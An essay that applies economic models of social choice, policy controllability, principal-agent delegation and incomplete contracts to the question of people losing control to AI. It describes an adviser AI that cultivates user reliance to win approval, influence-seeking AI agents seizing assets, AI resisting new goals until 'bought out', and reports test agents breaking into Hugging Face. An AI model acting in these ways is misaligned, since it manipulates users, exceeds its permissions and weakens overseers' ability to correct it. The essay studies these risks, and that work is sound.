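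If we can, there is a natural way to combine them. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by their average utility. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_n u_n,

give or take a constant. Suppose the councillors' utilities are as follows.

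| | Park | Housing | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Cal | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Total, equal weights | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Total, Ben counted twice | 20 | 22 | 23 |

The cycle is gone. The park wins with equal weights, but the market wins if Ben counts twice. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so whoever chooses them has power, much like whoever sets the agenda. Someone must also choose whom to include in the sum, and a copied AI system might claim a term for every copy.

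These replies are enough to answer the claim that a civilisation cannot have collective goals. It can have them relative to a rule for combining what its members want. Someone who says that humanity is losing control of its goals should therefore say which rule they are using and check whether their conclusion also holds under other reasonable rules.

### Why economists hold preferences fixed

All these rules treat people's preferences as given. If the chair persuaded Ann and Cal to want a depot more than anything else, the depot would win every vote, and the voting rule would still meet every condition. Arrow allowed for many possible sets of preferences only because someone designing a rule does not know in advance which set people will have. His theory does not cover what causes people's preferences to change.

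Economists have usually left others to decide whose goals count. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue "given ends". George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977, arguing that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person. They reasoned that a change in tastes could be used to explain any behaviour, so no evidence could prove the explanation wrong. Looking for a change in prices or incomes was harder but more informative. Even when someone comes to love music after years of listening, they argued, she has become better at enjoying it and her underlying tastes are the same.

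This is sensible if preferences change slowly and nobody can do much to steer them. Kulveit thinks neither will be true of people who live alongside much more capable AI. He compares them to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has her own preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by pressure or trickery but more often by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She also tends to pick up their religion and patriotism without being argued into them. Because children are so easily led, the law protects them from some kinds of influence. Adults may teach a child to like broccoli, but most countries punish those who groom children for sex. Kulveit suggests that adults might one day need similar protection from AI, and that economists could then no longer assume, as they usually do, that people are the best judges of their own interests.

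The comparison shows how someone could lose control of their goals without force or lies, but it assumes a gap in ability as large as the one between parent and child. The AI case could also be worse. Most parents want their children to become independent, and children do grow up, whereas an AI system might not have that aim and people might never outgrow their reliance on it. Adults may be better protected in one way, because they can consult several competing systems, while a small child has one set of parents.

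### How a preference spreads

Kulveit points out that a little-used branch of economics already models how parents shape their children's preferences. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published its standard model in 2001. There are two versions of some trait, such as two religions, and q is the share of people with the first. Parents try to pass on their own version and succeed with probability d1 if they have the first trait and d2 if they have the second. If they fail, the child copies someone chosen at random from the whole population. The share then changes according to

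dq/dt = q(1 − q)(d1 − d2).

A trait spreads when its holders make more effort to pass it on than holders of the other trait do. The factor q(1 − q) makes the change fastest when the population is evenly split and very slow when one trait is rare, because children then meet few people who have it.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose how hard to try to pass on their cultural trait. They judge their children's lives by their own values, so they want their trait to survive, and they try harder when it is rare. For example, suppose a share q of the population has trait 1 and the rest have trait 2, and the two groups of parents make efforts d1 = 0.5(1 − q) and d2 = 0.5q. From any mixed starting point, the population moves towards an even split. This helps to explain why small religious and ethnic groups often last for centuries.

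Suppose the first trait is wanting people to make important public decisions themselves, and the second is being content to leave them to AI. If AI systems used by children add a constant 0.3 to d2, the share who want people to decide falls from 50% towards 20%. At 20%, AI supplies three-quarters of the effort behind the second trait (0.3 of 0.4). If the systems add 0.5 or more, the share falls towards zero, because the effort of parents with the first trait never exceeds 0.5.

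This loss can be reversed at first. The share takes about five generations to recover to 40% if the AI systems stop when it is 20%, and about eleven if they stop when it is 2%. Once the last person with the trait is gone, the share stays at zero, however much effort anyone would have made.

The numbers are invented, and to estimate real ones researchers would have to separate the influence of AI from that of friends, schools and the news. In Bisin and Verdier's model, children acquire a trait once, so change takes generations. If daily conversations with an assistant can shift adults' preferences, the same equation might describe change over years instead. The version here also treats the AI systems' effort as exogenous, so it doesn't explain why they favour one trait. An economist who wanted to explain the decline would have to add the systems' builders and what they gain.

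### An adviser that only talks

An AI system might be able to take control of someone's decisions without changing what they want. Some safety researchers have proposed keeping AI systems in a "box", where they can answer questions but not act, and people would always be free to ignore the answers. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) models what happens if people gradually stop ignoring them. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not find the way alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

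Let ε_t be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round t. It changes according to

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t),

where η is how much the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser earns approval from the user, and users who rely on it more are assumed to approve more. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or one that is slightly less helpful but builds reliance.

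In Oberman's main example, building reliance loses the adviser 0.1 of approval now and gains it an extra 0.01 in each later round, and the adviser discounts each round by 5%. If the adviser builds reliance at the start of a 15-round session, the discounted gains total 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. Over 16 rounds, they total 0.102. The adviser's best strategy therefore switches from plain helpfulness to building reliance when the session becomes one round longer, even though its goals haven't changed.

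Oberman measures the person's loss with a disempowerment index. It compares what they could have achieved alone at the start with what they can now expect, and it breaks down into two losses and a credit:

disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit.

Suppose the person could originally have achieved an outcome worth 100 alone. Past advice has led them into a situation where the best they could do alone is worth 80, so displacement is 20. They now rely on the adviser so much that, if it gave the worst possible advice, they could be sure of only 50, so the channel loss is 80 − 50 = 30. The actual advice gets them 65, which is 15 above that minimum, so the credit is 15. The index is 20 + 30 − 15 = 35. If the advice were good enough, the index could be zero even with a large channel loss. The person would then be doing well but could not protect themselves if the adviser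 changed.

Oberman's main result concerns developers who check at launch that users barely rely on a system. Because the system can increase that reliance later, he proves that no such check can put a useful limit on the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. A permanent cap on reliance does limit the channel loss, though sometimes not by much. If the discount is 10% a round, a 5% cap guarantees only that the person loses no more than half of the maximum possible value. Regularly wiping the adviser's influence removes the incentive to build reliance if the sessions are short enough. Neither measure reverses displacement, so someone who sold their house because of bad advice does not get it back when they stop listening to the adviser.

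These proofs concern an imaginary adviser and assume that reliance raises approval. Without that assumption, the adviser would have no reason to build reliance. Oberman also leaves out people who reason from advice, such as a driver who guesses from a detour that there is traffic ahead and picks her own route. Two other omissions are changes in what people want and the loss of skills through disuse, which would make the problem worse. The model has only one person and one adviser. A cap on reliance must come from outside their relationship, but if regulators also take advice from AI, there may be nobody outside such a relationship to impose one.

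### When the standard of judgement changes

The disempowerment index values every outcome by the preferences the person had at the start. Some such choice is necessary, because a welfare comparison has no single answer when the change being judged also alters the preferences used to judge it. Suppose a woman does her own research, which she values at 1, and values reading summaries at 0. After a year with an assistant, she reads summaries instead and the two values have swapped. Her welfare has fallen from 1 to 0 by her old preferences and risen from 0 to 1 by her new ones. Both calculations are correct, and neither set of preferences takes priority over the other. Pareto efficiency does not help, since whether she is worse off depends on which preferences we use.

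Ian Little made a related point against Arrow in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason to expect the new order to correspond to the old one. Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences, as Oberman does, prevents an AI system from improving its score by changing what people want. But it would also count most of education as harm, because few adults live as they would have wished at the age of five. Using their later preferences instead would count anyone who had been made to love their situation as well off. We could ask what people would want if they were fully informed, but much of their information might come from the AI system being judged.

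Some comparisons still hold after a person's preferences change. Oberman proves that, in the same situation, relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee for themselves, whichever preferences we use to value it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done and that the person's own plans do not draw on its advice. The woman who now likes summaries has also become less able to make sure she gets good ones. She and her former self disagree about how she should spend her day, but they could agree that she has less power over it. The exception is someone who has become equally content with any outcome, and so has lost nothing by their own standard.

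## Steering an economy with policy instruments

Even when people agree on what they want, their government may not be able to achieve it. Economists studying this problem defined what it means to control a whole economy. The definition goes back to Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945. *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) traces it from his work in the early 1950s through two decades of success, near-abandonment in the 1970s and a partial revival.

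Economists usually take a policy as given and work out its effects on prices and jobs. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, started instead with the values a government wants for certain variables, called targets, and asked how it should set its instruments, such as tax rates, to produce them. The government controls its targets if it can bring them to any values it chooses.

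### Counting instruments

Suppose inflation is 5% and 75% of adults have jobs. The government wants to lower inflation to 2% and keep employment at 75%. Its only instrument is the interest rate, and each percentage point it adds lowers inflation by one point and employment by half a point. No interest rate achieves both targets, because the 3-point rise that brings inflation down to 2% also reduces employment to 73.5%.

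In this example, the government can also change its spending. Each extra 1% of national income it spends raises inflation by half a point and employment by one point. If it raises the interest rate by 4 points and spending by 2% of national income, inflation falls to 2% and employment stays at 75%.

In general, the targets y depend on the instruments x according to

y = Rx + b,

where R lists the effect of each instrument on each target and b is what would happen anyway. Tinbergen's rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. An instrument is independent if no combination of the others has the same effects. If spending raised inflation by one point and employment by half a point, it would only be the interest rate in reverse, and the government would still have just one instrument. Real interest rates and budgets may come close to this, because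 both work largely by changing how much people spend.

A government can lose control in this sense without anyone taking it, by adopting another target or giving up an instrument. Countries that joined the euro, for example, gave up setting their own interest rates. A government can regain control by finding another independent instrument or dropping a target. Tinbergen (1959) noted that a policy of complete laissez-faire, if one ever existed, would have no aims, and took a fully regulated war economy as the other extreme. As with Chin and colleagues' test, a government can always meet this standard by giving up enough of its goals.

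Henri Theil, another Dutch economist, dropped the requirement to hit every target exactly. In his model, the government minimises a penalty for missing them. If the penalty is the sum of the squared misses and the interest rate is the only instrument, the best policy is to raise the rate by 2.4 points, which leaves inflation at 2.6% and employment at 73.8%. Even a government with almost no influence has a best policy in this sense, so officials can choose well without being in control.

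### One instrument, used repeatedly

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a condition for controlling systems that change over time. Suppose the n variables in the list y change according to

y_{t+1} = A y_t + C x_t,

where A describes how this year's values affect next year's, and C describes the effects of the instruments. Some sequence of instrument settings can take the system from any starting point to any other if and only if

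rank [C, AC, A^2 C, …, A^(n−1) C] = n.

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the instruments can move the system. C contains their immediate effects, AC their effects a year later, and so on.

For example, let e be how far employment is above its target, p how far inflation is above its target, and i how far the interest rate is above its normal level. Suppose that

e_{t+1} = 0.5e_t − i_t and p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.5e_t.

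The interest rate now affects inflation only through employment, a year later. With employment listed first, C is (−1, 0) and AC is (−0.5, −0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the central bank can reach both targets. If inflation is 3 points too high, the bank sets the interest rate 6 points above normal for a year and then 3 points below normal for a year. Employment drops by 6 points, which brings inflation down to its target by the end of the second year. By then, employment is also back where it started.

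One instrument can therefore reach two targets if the bank can miss them for a while. If employment had no effect on inflation, the rank would be 1 and no sequence of interest rates would bring inflation down. The rank doesn't measure the harm done in reaching the targets, and in a large country, losing 6 points of employment means losing millions of jobs. The rank also doesn't account for limits on the instruments, such as the difficulty of cutting interest rates far below zero.

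### Doing less when unsure

So far the government has known exactly what its instruments do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out what it should do if it does not. Suppose inflation is 3 points too high, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by either 0 or 2 points, with equal probability. The average effect is 1 point, so a government that ignored the uncertainty would raise the rate by 3. Inflation would then end up 3 points too high or 3 points too low, an average squared miss of 9. If it raises the rate by only 1.5, inflation ends up either 3 points too high or exactly on target, and the average squared miss is 4.5. This is the lowest it can achieve. In general, the best change in the instrument is

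x = gm/(m² + σ²),

where g is the gap to close, m is the average effect of the instrument and σ² is the variance of that effect.

Uncertainty about outside events, such as next year's oil price, does not call for the same caution. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England working paper, found both results in a five-equation model of the British economy. But caution can be a mistake when a problem grows if left alone, and *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (Reinhart, 2003) reports that many later studies have found exceptions to Brainard's advice.

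If AI made the effects of taxes and interest rates harder to predict, governments following Brainard's advice would use them less. Those governments would then have less control over the economy, even though they still had all their policy instruments and were making sensible decisions.

### People who see the policy coming

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that economists could not use equations like these to compare policies, an argument known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate the equations from past behaviour, which depended on what people expected at the time. A new policy changes those expectations, so people behave differently and the old estimates no longer apply.

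One of his examples is consumer spending, which depends on the income people expect over the long run. Suppose a household's income usually rises and falls from year to year, so it spends only £20 of an unexpected £100 and saves the rest. An economist who relied on this record would predict that a new annual grant of £100 would also raise its spending by £20. But if the household knows the grant is permanent, it might spend £90 of it. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well over short periods. But their users kept adjusting them to recent errors, and accurate forecasts under an existing policy are no evidence that a model can predict what would happen under a different one.

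In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that control theory is the wrong tool for economic planning even if the planner knows how the economy works and everyone agrees on the goal. One of their examples is about houses on a flood plain. To add illustrative numbers, suppose 100 families would each gain £40,000 from living there, but floods would cost each of them £100,000. The government could prevent the floods by building levees for £6 million. The best outcome is for nobody to live there, so the government announces that it will not build levees.

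If the families believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once 100 houses are standing, levees would prevent £10 million of damage for £6 million, and the government would then want to build them. So the families move in, and the government builds the levees. The families gain £4 million, the levees cost £6 million, and society as a whole is £2 million worse off. The government's goal never changed, and it chose the best action available each time. Its original plan was time-inconsistent, meaning that the government would no longer want to carry it out when the time came. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observes that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on a conflict between citizens.

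Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory is ruled out even if families can only partly predict government policy. They also simulated a government that used a tax credit to steady investment. It estimated how firms behaved, chose the best policy for that behaviour, saw firms change their behaviour, and started again. The process usually settled on a policy, but Kydland and Prescott could always find a better one, typically much better. In one case the first two rounds helped, but the final results were clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another the process never settled, and the economy's swings grew with every round.

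"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) proposed binding governments to simple rules that are hard to change. For example, the US Congress could legislate rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only after two years. Such rules help a government achieve a goal that it doesn't later change. But control over civilisation includes the ability to revise goals, and a rule that holds a government to its commitments can also prevent people from doing this.

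### Control among several players

Acocella and colleagues replied by reviving Tinbergen's rule and applying it to games, in which every player has its own targets and instruments. *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) proves two main results about such games. A player satisfies what the paper calls the golden rule if it has as many independent instruments as targets.

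- If exactly one player satisfies the golden rule, the other players' policies have no effect on the targets they share with it.
- If at least two players satisfy it and want different values for a shared target, the game has no equilibrium.

In the example with two instruments, the central bank could control the interest rate and the government the budget. Suppose the bank's only goal is 2% inflation, while the government wants 4% inflation and high employment. Whatever the government spends, the bank can set an interest rate that brings inflation back to 2%, so the government has no influence over inflation. If the government stopped caring about employment, it too would have one instrument for one target. The bank would then raise the interest rate by 3 points, the government would raise spending by 4% of national income, the bank would increase its total rise to 5 points, the government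 would increase its total rise to 8%, and so on without end.

Having fewer goals is therefore an advantage. The bank controls inflation because that is its only goal, while the government has to use its one instrument for two purposes. People want many things from their civilisation, but an AI system that pursued only one of them, and had one effective instrument for it, could determine that outcome for everyone.

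The theorems assume that a player loses nothing by using an instrument. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues treat any such loss as an extra target, so a player who incurs one never satisfies the golden rule. Each side then usually has some influence, but neither gets exactly what it wants. Using most real instruments involves some loss, so complete control is an extreme case, which a player approaches as these losses shrink.

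The same three economists also show that a government with enough independent instruments can still reach its targets when people anticipate its policy. It has no reason to abandon its plan later, because it cannot do better. On the flood plain, levees alone cannot prevent both flood damage and wasteful building. An enforceable ban on building there would add a second instrument, and with no houses to protect, the government would have no reason to build levees.

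*Policy and Controllability under Rational Expectations* (Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella, 2009) adds that announcements can serve as extra instruments, because people who believe them act before the policy takes effect. A government may then reach its targets sooner, or with fewer conventional instruments. Exceptions include some standard models of inflation in which expectations cancel out the policy in the long run. The government must also know how people's expectations respond to its policies. The result answers the claim that control is impossible when people look ahead, but leaves Lucas's practical problem of estimating what a new policy would do.

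### Steering a civilisation

A civilisation has no single policy-maker, but it may not need one. Acocella and colleagues describe implicit coalitions, in which players who agree on the values of their shared targets act as one player if they have enough instruments between them. Governments that agreed about CFCs could have worked this way even without a formal treaty. But if every country uses its own instrument to set its trade balance, at least one must fail, because one country's surplus is another's deficit. Acocella and colleagues see three possible outcomes: a country gives up using its instrument, someone coordinates the countries, or they engage in economic warfare.

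A more serious difficulty is that people or machines have to operate the instruments, whereas in the equations each instrument takes whatever value the government chooses. A tax requires inspectors, and an interest rate affects the economy through the decisions of banks. If AI systems took over this work, a government would still formally have the instruments, but it would control them only if the systems followed its instructions. Using one system for many instruments could also make them less independent, because a shared fault or aim might change them all at once.

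Firms in an AI-run economy might also predict the government's actions better than the government could predict theirs. If they adapted within hours, the government's estimates would be out of date almost as soon as it made them. Governments could use AI too, so they would not necessarily fall behind. Accurate prediction would help a government that kept its promises, because firms would respond to its announcements sooner. But it would hurt a government in the flood-plain position, because everyone could see that it would break its promises.

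The Lucas critique makes it hard to know how strongly an instrument works, but a government with fewer independent instruments than targets still cannot reliably meet all its targets at once. This resembles the later idea of requisite variety, that a controller needs enough distinct responses for the disturbances it faces. Suppose a country has ten targets and twelve instruments, and hands seven of the instruments to one AI system. If the system moved those seven together for a purpose of its own, they would count as at most one instrument, and the country would have at most six for its ten targets. It could reuse some instruments over time, as the central bank did with its interest rate, but it would miss some targets along the way.

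## Delegation to agents who know more than their principals

A government that hands seven of its instruments to an AI system has delegated their use. Economists study delegation with the principal-agent model, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. Shareholders delegate to a chief executive, patients to a surgeon, and software companies increasingly to AI systems that write their code. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does, and it may want something different.

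In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) describe two problems that arise when an agent knows more than its principal. In moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does once it has the job. In adverse selection, she cannot see what kind of agent she is taking on. They argue that AI agents built on language models cause both. A supervisor does not see everything such an agent has read, cannot work out from its internal parameters what it will do, and may get only a selective account of its reasoning.

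### What hidden effort costs

Suppose the owner of a firm hires a manager to launch a product. All amounts are in thousands of pounds. Without any effort from the manager, the launch succeeds with probability 0.5. Effort raises this to 0.8 and costs him 3, meaning that he would need 3 to make up for the trouble. The owner can see whether the launch succeeded but not how hard he worked, so she offers a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. He works if

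0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b.

The lowest bonus that achieves this is 10. On average he receives 0.8 × 10 = 8, which leaves him 5 after the cost of his effort. If his alternative to the job is worth nothing, this 5 is his agency rent, the amount he gains above the least he would have accepted. He gets it because the owner cannot fully observe him. If she could, she would pay him 3 and he would have no rent.

If effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p0 to p1, the bonus is c/(p1 − p0) and the rent is p0c/(p1 − p0). If c is 3 and effort raises the chance only from 0.7 to 0.8, the bonus is 30 and the rent is 21. The owner has to pay more when the result reveals less about the effort.

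Some worthwhile work also goes undone. If a successful launch is worth 40 to the owner, she earns 0.8 × 40 − 8 = 24 by paying the bonus and 20 by paying nothing, so she pays it. If a launch is worth only 20, effort would still add 6 at a cost of 3, but she would have to spend 8 to get it, so she doesn't offer the bonus.

The rent exists only because the manager can't pay for the job. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) traces this version of the model to Sappington (1983), in which the principal may not charge the agent. If the owner could charge an entry fee of 5, the manager would still work and his rent would disappear. Competition from equally able managers with no money would not remove the rent, since anyone who accepted a smaller bonus would have no reason to work. The wage premium in Bowles and Gintis's theory of employment works in much the same way.

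### When the agent can take more than its pay

The worst this manager can do is idle, which costs the owner 12 in average sales (0.3 × 40). Suppose he can also try to seize an asset of hers worth 1,000, such as the patents behind the product. He succeeds with probability q. If he fails, she dismisses him and he loses his rent of 5. He therefore compares 1,000q with 5, and the rent deters him only if q is below 0.5%.

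The owner could pay him more, but to deter a manager with a 20% chance of success she would have to raise his rent to 200, five times what the launch could earn her. A longer relationship helps, because he would also lose future rents. If he expects a rent of 5 every year and discounts the future at 5% a year, the job is worth 100 to him, which is enough to deter him if his chance of success is no more than 10%. Punishment also helps, if someone can inflict it. In a one-year job, a penalty worth about 244 is enough to deter a manager with a 20% chance of success, but the penalty would have to be 98,500 if his chance were 99%.

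Textbook models leave the seizure out, in effect setting q to zero. They assume that courts enforce contracts and protect property, and that the agent's worst possible action does limited damage. The standard result is reassuring mostly because of these two assumptions. The manager is rational in both versions of the example, but he collects a rent of 5 in the first and tries to take the patents in the second once his chance of getting them exceeds 0.5%.

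### The dispute over influence-seeking AI

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control without a sudden attack by a single powerful system. In the first part of his scenario, organisations use AI to pursue measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals gradually diverge from what people want. In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. They do well by whatever standard people use to judge them, so people keep giving them more to do. Eventually many of them fail at once, for example when automated companies make off with the money, and people cannot recover.

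The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) that this did not fit the large literature on agency failures. He accepted that AI systems might earn more than people, save, and eventually own most capital, but he took Christiano to be predicting that agency problems would grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people would end up far worse off. Hanson expected the problems and the benefits to grow roughly in proportion, as in the launch example, where doubling the stakes and the cost of effort doubles both the manager's rent and the owner's profit.

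Hanson listed conditions that economists have found make delegation harder, including noisy results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. The agents' intelligence was not on the list. The models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents' rents in them are still modest. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or kingdom. He doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and argued that anyone who thought AI was radically different should explain why.

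Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, responded with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019). Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed and probably killed him, and the chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Advisers have also deposed plenty of adult rulers. Armstrong thinks economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. If he is right, Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI in the same way.

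One reader objected that a list of deposed kings is a biased sample, and that to learn whether a gap in ability is dangerous, we would have to compare how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned children only because Hanson had, and that his point was that the economic literature rarely if ever covers being deposed. Another commenter pointed out that we can't use a model in which every agent is perfectly rational to study what happens as agents become cleverer. This seems right, and it weakens Hanson's argument considerably. In the patent example, greater intelligence would matter by raising q or by revealing ways to seize the patents that the owner had not thought of, and the standard model includes neither effect.

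When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents, for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), he said he expected ordinary ones. These would make AI systems collectively richer while people also became richer in absolute terms. He thought people would still lose, because they care about their share of influence over the future, and would lose much more if there were a conflict. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless the two countries fight. Hanson and Christiano had therefore been arguing partly about different quantities. Principal-agent models can help to estimate the rents, but they do not cover what agents later do with them.

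Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a very capable system does enormous harm by pursuing a simple goal in a way its designers did not foresee. Nearly all principal-agent models rule this out because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do so would kill everyone. Garrett said that such a model was easy to write down, and that economists may have neglected it because its conclusion is so obvious. He added that the literature should not be taken to show that such incentives cannot arise. OpenAI's test agents did something similar on a much smaller scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face in search of answers.

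Their extensive search also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They found the models brittle, since small changes to the task or to what the principal can observe may completely change the best contract. They concluded that there is no general answer to how large AI rents will be. More complex tasks would increase the rents, while the ease of copying AI systems might reduce them by increasing competition. A 2026 guide for economists, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, suggests one reason for such gaps in the research. Economists like to study trade-offs, so a paper about an outright catastrophe may be hard to publish.

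Carlier and Davidson were less worried than Armstrong about unenforceable contracts. They thought people could enforce contracts with AI systems about as clever as themselves, or use other AI systems to do it, and would soon stop using any system they could not hold to its terms. A reader doubted that people would notice the problem so quickly. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

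Hanson was unimpressed by the review. He wrote that people can always complain that economists' conclusions are sensitive to unproven assumptions, and that the same complaint would apply to any theory in any field. He also argued that models of unaware principals can be useful even if their conclusions are obvious, since supply and demand is a useful model with fairly obvious conclusions. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, he argued, so researchers would have plenty of opportunity to add anything important that the standard models were missing. Another defender argued that "contract" is best understood here as a metaphor for the motives that developers give an AI system, and that a system would enforce its own motives without courts.

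Hanson is right that economists could build such models, but they would have to specify how likely a principal is to overlook a catastrophic action, which is what is in dispute. Under the metaphor, the problem arises earlier, because developers would first need to be sure that training had produced the motives they intended.

### What a contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this fact in the 1980s and 1990s. In their theory, the owner of an asset has residual control rights, which are rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

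For example, a baker could spend 30 learning to use a special oven, which would raise profits by 50. Suppose someone else owns the oven, and no contract can specify in advance how the two should use it. Once the baker has spent the money, the owner can refuse access until they renegotiate. If they split the 50 equally, the baker gets 25, which is less than the 30 spent. The baker foresees this and doesn't invest. A baker who owned the oven would keep the whole 50 and invest. Ownership therefore affects what people do as well as who gets the money.

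Owning something gives people the right to decide about it, but they need to know enough to use that right. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, the principal learns enough to make her own choice with probability E, and the agent learns enough with probability e. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts its proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

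Suppose a family owns all of a company that an AI system manages, and the system is always informed (e = 1). If the family understands 60% of decisions well enough to choose for itself, the system decides the other 40%. If the business grows more complicated and the family understands only 1%, the system decides 99%. The family still has all its shares and can overrule or dismiss the system at any time. A whole population could be in the same position.

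The family might lose real authority through a series of sensible choices. Suppose that in a typical decision the family's best option is worth 100 to it, the system's proposal is worth 95, and checking the proposal properly costs 8. Checking would gain the family at most 5, so it stops. If the value of the proposals later falls to 80, checking would be worth the cost, but the family is no longer doing it. Occasional spot checks would reveal a drop of that size, provided someone in the family still knew how to do them. As long as courts uphold its formal authority, the family can regain real authority by learning the business again or hiring an independent adviser. The loss becomes lasting if no amount of study would be enough, or if dismissing the system no longer has an effect.

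In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can sometimes do better by staying ignorant, because an agent that expects her to overrule it has less reason to find things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that designers of advanced AI could face a similar choice between a system that performs well and one that gives people the information they need to oversee it. Without that information, for instance, people may not know when to press an off switch.

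Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more broadly that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, is an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out for much the same reasons as lawyers do. They cannot think of every situation, covering more of them costs money, and they don't know how to specify some of what they want. They may also plan to fill the gaps later. In human contracts, a party may have to pay the other to change the terms, and they speculate that people might similarly have to "buy out" a powerful AI system before it would accept a new goal.

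If a company rewards an AI system for the number of complaints it closes, the system may close them without solving anyone's problem. This is the first part of Christiano's scenario at the scale of one firm. A partial remedy is to weaken the reward, which economists have shown can be better when only part of a job is measurable, because it distorts the unmeasurable part less.

To address the remaining gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI systems that can work out implied terms as people do. Law and custom usually supply the terms missing from contracts between people. For example, a courier whose instructions mention only speed knows not to drive across a garden. Giving AI systems this ability could help a great deal with honest misunderstandings, but it would help less with an agent that understands the missing term and expects to gain by ignoring it.

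### Using an agent that might be hostile

Other economists have asked how much a principal can guarantee herself when she knows little about the agent. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that if she knows only some of the actions the agent can take, she gets the best guarantee by paying it a fixed share of output. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the conditions for this result, including that both parties care only about average payoffs and that the agent's pay cannot be negative.

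Suppose the only plan the principal knows of produces 100 on average and costs the agent 4. She offers the agent 20% of output. The known plan would give it 20 − 4 = 16, so it will choose a different plan only if that plan gives it at least 16. Since no plan has a negative cost, 20% of the new plan's output must average at least 16, so the output must average at least 80. The principal keeps 80% of that, so she gets at least 64 on average whichever plan the agent chooses. No other percentage guarantees her as much. If she instead promised a bonus of 20 for any output of 50 or more, an agent that found an effortless way to produce exactly 50 would leave her with 30.

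The guarantee holds only if output is never negative. Suppose the agent discovers a plan that produces 150 with probability 0.9 and loses 2,000 with probability 0.1. The agent bears none of the loss, so its share is worth 27 on average and it prefers this plan to the known one. The principal gets an average of 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −92. The guarantee also fails if the agent can simply take the output, which amounts to a plan with a negative cost.

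The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, that Carroll's result assumes the agent can take no action, such as corporate sabotage, that would severely harm the principal. It lists as an open problem what arrangement would be best without that assumption when making an AI system safer also makes it less useful. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Carroll values the theorem less as a literal description than as a way to show what a principal can guarantee with very little information. Even under his assumptions, a fixed share is best only among contracts that leave nothing to chance. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that choosing at random between several percentages can do better, sometimes by an arbitrarily large margin. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies what happens if the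 principal can learn about unknown actions from repeated dealings, but she can learn this way only if she survives the first harmful action.

A different approach is to limit what the agent can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a hospital that knows 40% of patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and treating nobody is worth 0. The hospital gives an AI system some attribute that divides the patients into groups, and the system reports how many in each group need treatment. An aligned system tells the truth, while a misaligned one tries to do harm, but its report must match the known figure of 40%.

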